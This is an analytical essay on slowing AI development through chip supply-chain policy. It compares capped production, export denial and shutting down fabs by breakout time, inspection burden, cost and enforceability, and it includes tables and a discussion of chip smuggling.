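The idea of slowing AI by restricting chip factories is older than today's accelerators. In the early 2010s, the writer Gwern Branwen published an essay on how governments could slow Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The essay was about brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, which would need enormous computing power. Gwern argued that governments could delay brain emulation by regulating fabs, because cheap computing depended on ever more advanced fabs, which were expensive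 and vulnerable to state action. At the time, no company was selling chips made with EUV, and more companies were competing at the leading edge than now.

A 2026 proposal goes much further and would have governments dismantle the AI supply chain. They would get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, and end much of the work of companies that develop AI hardware. They would compensate the companies and offer high prices to anyone who handed in an unregistered chip. Some supporters would also destroy EUV machines and the equipment that builds them, and break up the teams that know how to use it. Afterwards, governments would watch for attempts to rebuild, perhaps by keeping track of former chip engineers.

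Supporters of closing the factories see it as the least intrusive way to stop AI. They argue that as training gets cheaper, governments that leave the hardware in place will have to monitor more and more of what people do with computers, or will panic after a disaster and start bombing data centres. Without the hardware, governments would need to watch only a small industry. Supporters also argue that consumers would give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops have improved only slowly in recent years. The AI Futures Project also takes a shutdown seriously, and wrote in an online discussion that its own version might even be better than Plan A.

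The strongest argument for closure is that it could take a long time to reverse. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled both the chips and the supply chain. They don't derive the figure in detail, but it is plausible for a country that would have to recreate the lithography machines before it could equip a fab.

The estimate is much too high if governments close only the most advanced fabs. Immersion DUV machines can make 7 nm accelerators, and many fabs use the same machines for memory, car chips and network equipment. A state that kept those fabs would need to develop or recover a 7 nm process, convert some production lines and find enough memory. That might take only a few years with engineers who had done it before. For a delay of a decade, governments would probably have to destroy or strictly control the immersion machines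 too, which would affect much more than AI.

Even a narrower closure would do more harm than its supporters suggest. People would still need to replace broken phones, even if they might not mind phones no longer improving. The most advanced phone and laptop processors come from the same kinds of fab as accelerators, so manufacturers would have to redesign them for older processes, and older fabs might not have the capacity to make enough. Hospitals, scientists and companies would lose AI tools they already use. At least one supporter expects a huge stock-market crash. According to CNAS, five companies plan to spend almost $700 billion in one year, and much of that spending would have no purpose without AI chips.

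Governments could reduce these losses by closing only accelerator production and leaving existing chips in service. But until the old chips wore out, breakout time would be no longer than under a cap. Closure would also make a hidden stock of chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 accelerators would be far behind the legal projects in Plan A, but after a shutdown it might be the most powerful AI project in the world. If its researchers made training 10 to 100 times more efficient over a decade, those chips could do the work of 1 to 10 million chips today.

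### Comparing breakout times, inspections and costs

The table compares how long one state would need for the same 10²⁹ FLOP training run, using the earlier assumption that 3.2 million H100s could finish it in a year. It also assumes that methods don't improve and that the state can use all its chips at once. The starting figure of 5 million H100-equivalents is only illustrative.

| Policy | H100-equivalents the state holds | Time to finish the run |
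|---|---|---|
| Monitored production, after hundredfold growth | 500 million | About 2 days |
| Capped production | 5 million | Just under 8 months |
| Denial, with China's stock at the end of 2025 | About 2 million | About 19 months |
| Closure of fabs only, at the start | 5 million | Just under 8 months |
| Closure of fabs only, four years later | 1 million | About 3 years |
| Closure of fabs and destruction of chips | None | A decade or more, on MIRI's estimate |

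The fifth row assumes that 20% of the original chips wear out each year. A state that expected to break out could keep more of them running by maintaining them well. The denial row covers only the country denied equipment, whose stock would keep growing through smuggling and production at its own fabs. Denial would place no limit on the United States.

How much a cap helps depends on how large a training run must be to be dangerous. With 5 million H100-equivalents, a state could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two days. If a run that size were dangerous, neither monitoring nor a cap would give other states time to respond, and only removing existing chips would. If only runs of 10²⁹ FLOP or more were dangerous, a cap could preserve months of warning that would be lost with unlimited production.

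| Policy | Work for inspectors | Main cost | States outside | Enforcement it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored production | Follow each accelerator from fab to data centre | Inspections and exposed trade secrets | No chips or machines from members | Sanctions, then disruption of AI projects |
| Capped production | The same, plus certified destruction of old chips | Lost growth in AI services | The same, but outsiders could sell scarce chips | The same, plus penalties for exceeding quotas |
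| Denial | None inside fabs, but much work for customs officers | Lost sales and disputes with allies | The main target is outside by design | Export licences and pressure on suppliers |
| Closure | Confirm that fabs stay shut and look for new ones | Lost AI, and some phone and computer chips | They would have to close their fabs too | Readiness to stop rebuilding, by force if necessary |

A cap seems the best of the four for the first years of a pause, if governments also restrict research and limit new fabs. People could keep using AI, and breakout time would not shrink with every batch a plant shipped. A cap needs nearly all the inspections that monitored production needs, so governments could begin with monitoring and add the cap once they trusted the counts. Closure makes more sense for individual plants that inspectors can't monitor, which is how Article VI uses it. Closing the whole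 industry would be justified only if the danger were severe enough to justify removing the existing chips too, since leaving them in service would give up most of the extra time.

States outside the agreement would be a growing problem under every policy that made accelerators scarce. If most of the world closed its fabs, one country that kept a working fab would control the supply of new accelerators. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states by offering benefits such as security and access to AI for permitted uses, and by sanctioning states that the benefits did not persuade. Plan A would offer other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but no real vote. Astral Codex Ten confidently predicts that they would accept, because all the important companies and factories are in the United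 States, China, or dependent states kept on "very short leashes".

The Dutch response to the MATCH Act gives reason to doubt that confidence. The Netherlands is a close American ally, yet it is resisting a bill that threatens about a fifth of ASML's sales. A cap could threaten a larger share, and closure would end the company's most advanced business. A joint request from Washington and Beijing would be harder to refuse than an American one, and compensation would help. Even so, governments planning a cap or closure should expect to bargain with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

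Enforcement is also weaker than most of these plans assume. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, finds that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China after years of export controls, through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia, and an importer that has handled $4.6 billion of chips. A treaty would have the advantage over export controls that China would help enforce it. But customs checks would do little against a state that had openly withdrawn and had its own fabs. MIRI's draft would let members escalate from sanctions to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. Plan A calls its threat to destroy a cheating state's data centres "mutually assured compute destruction". By Forethought's argument, the threat would have to cover fabs too, and attacking another country's fabs could start a war.
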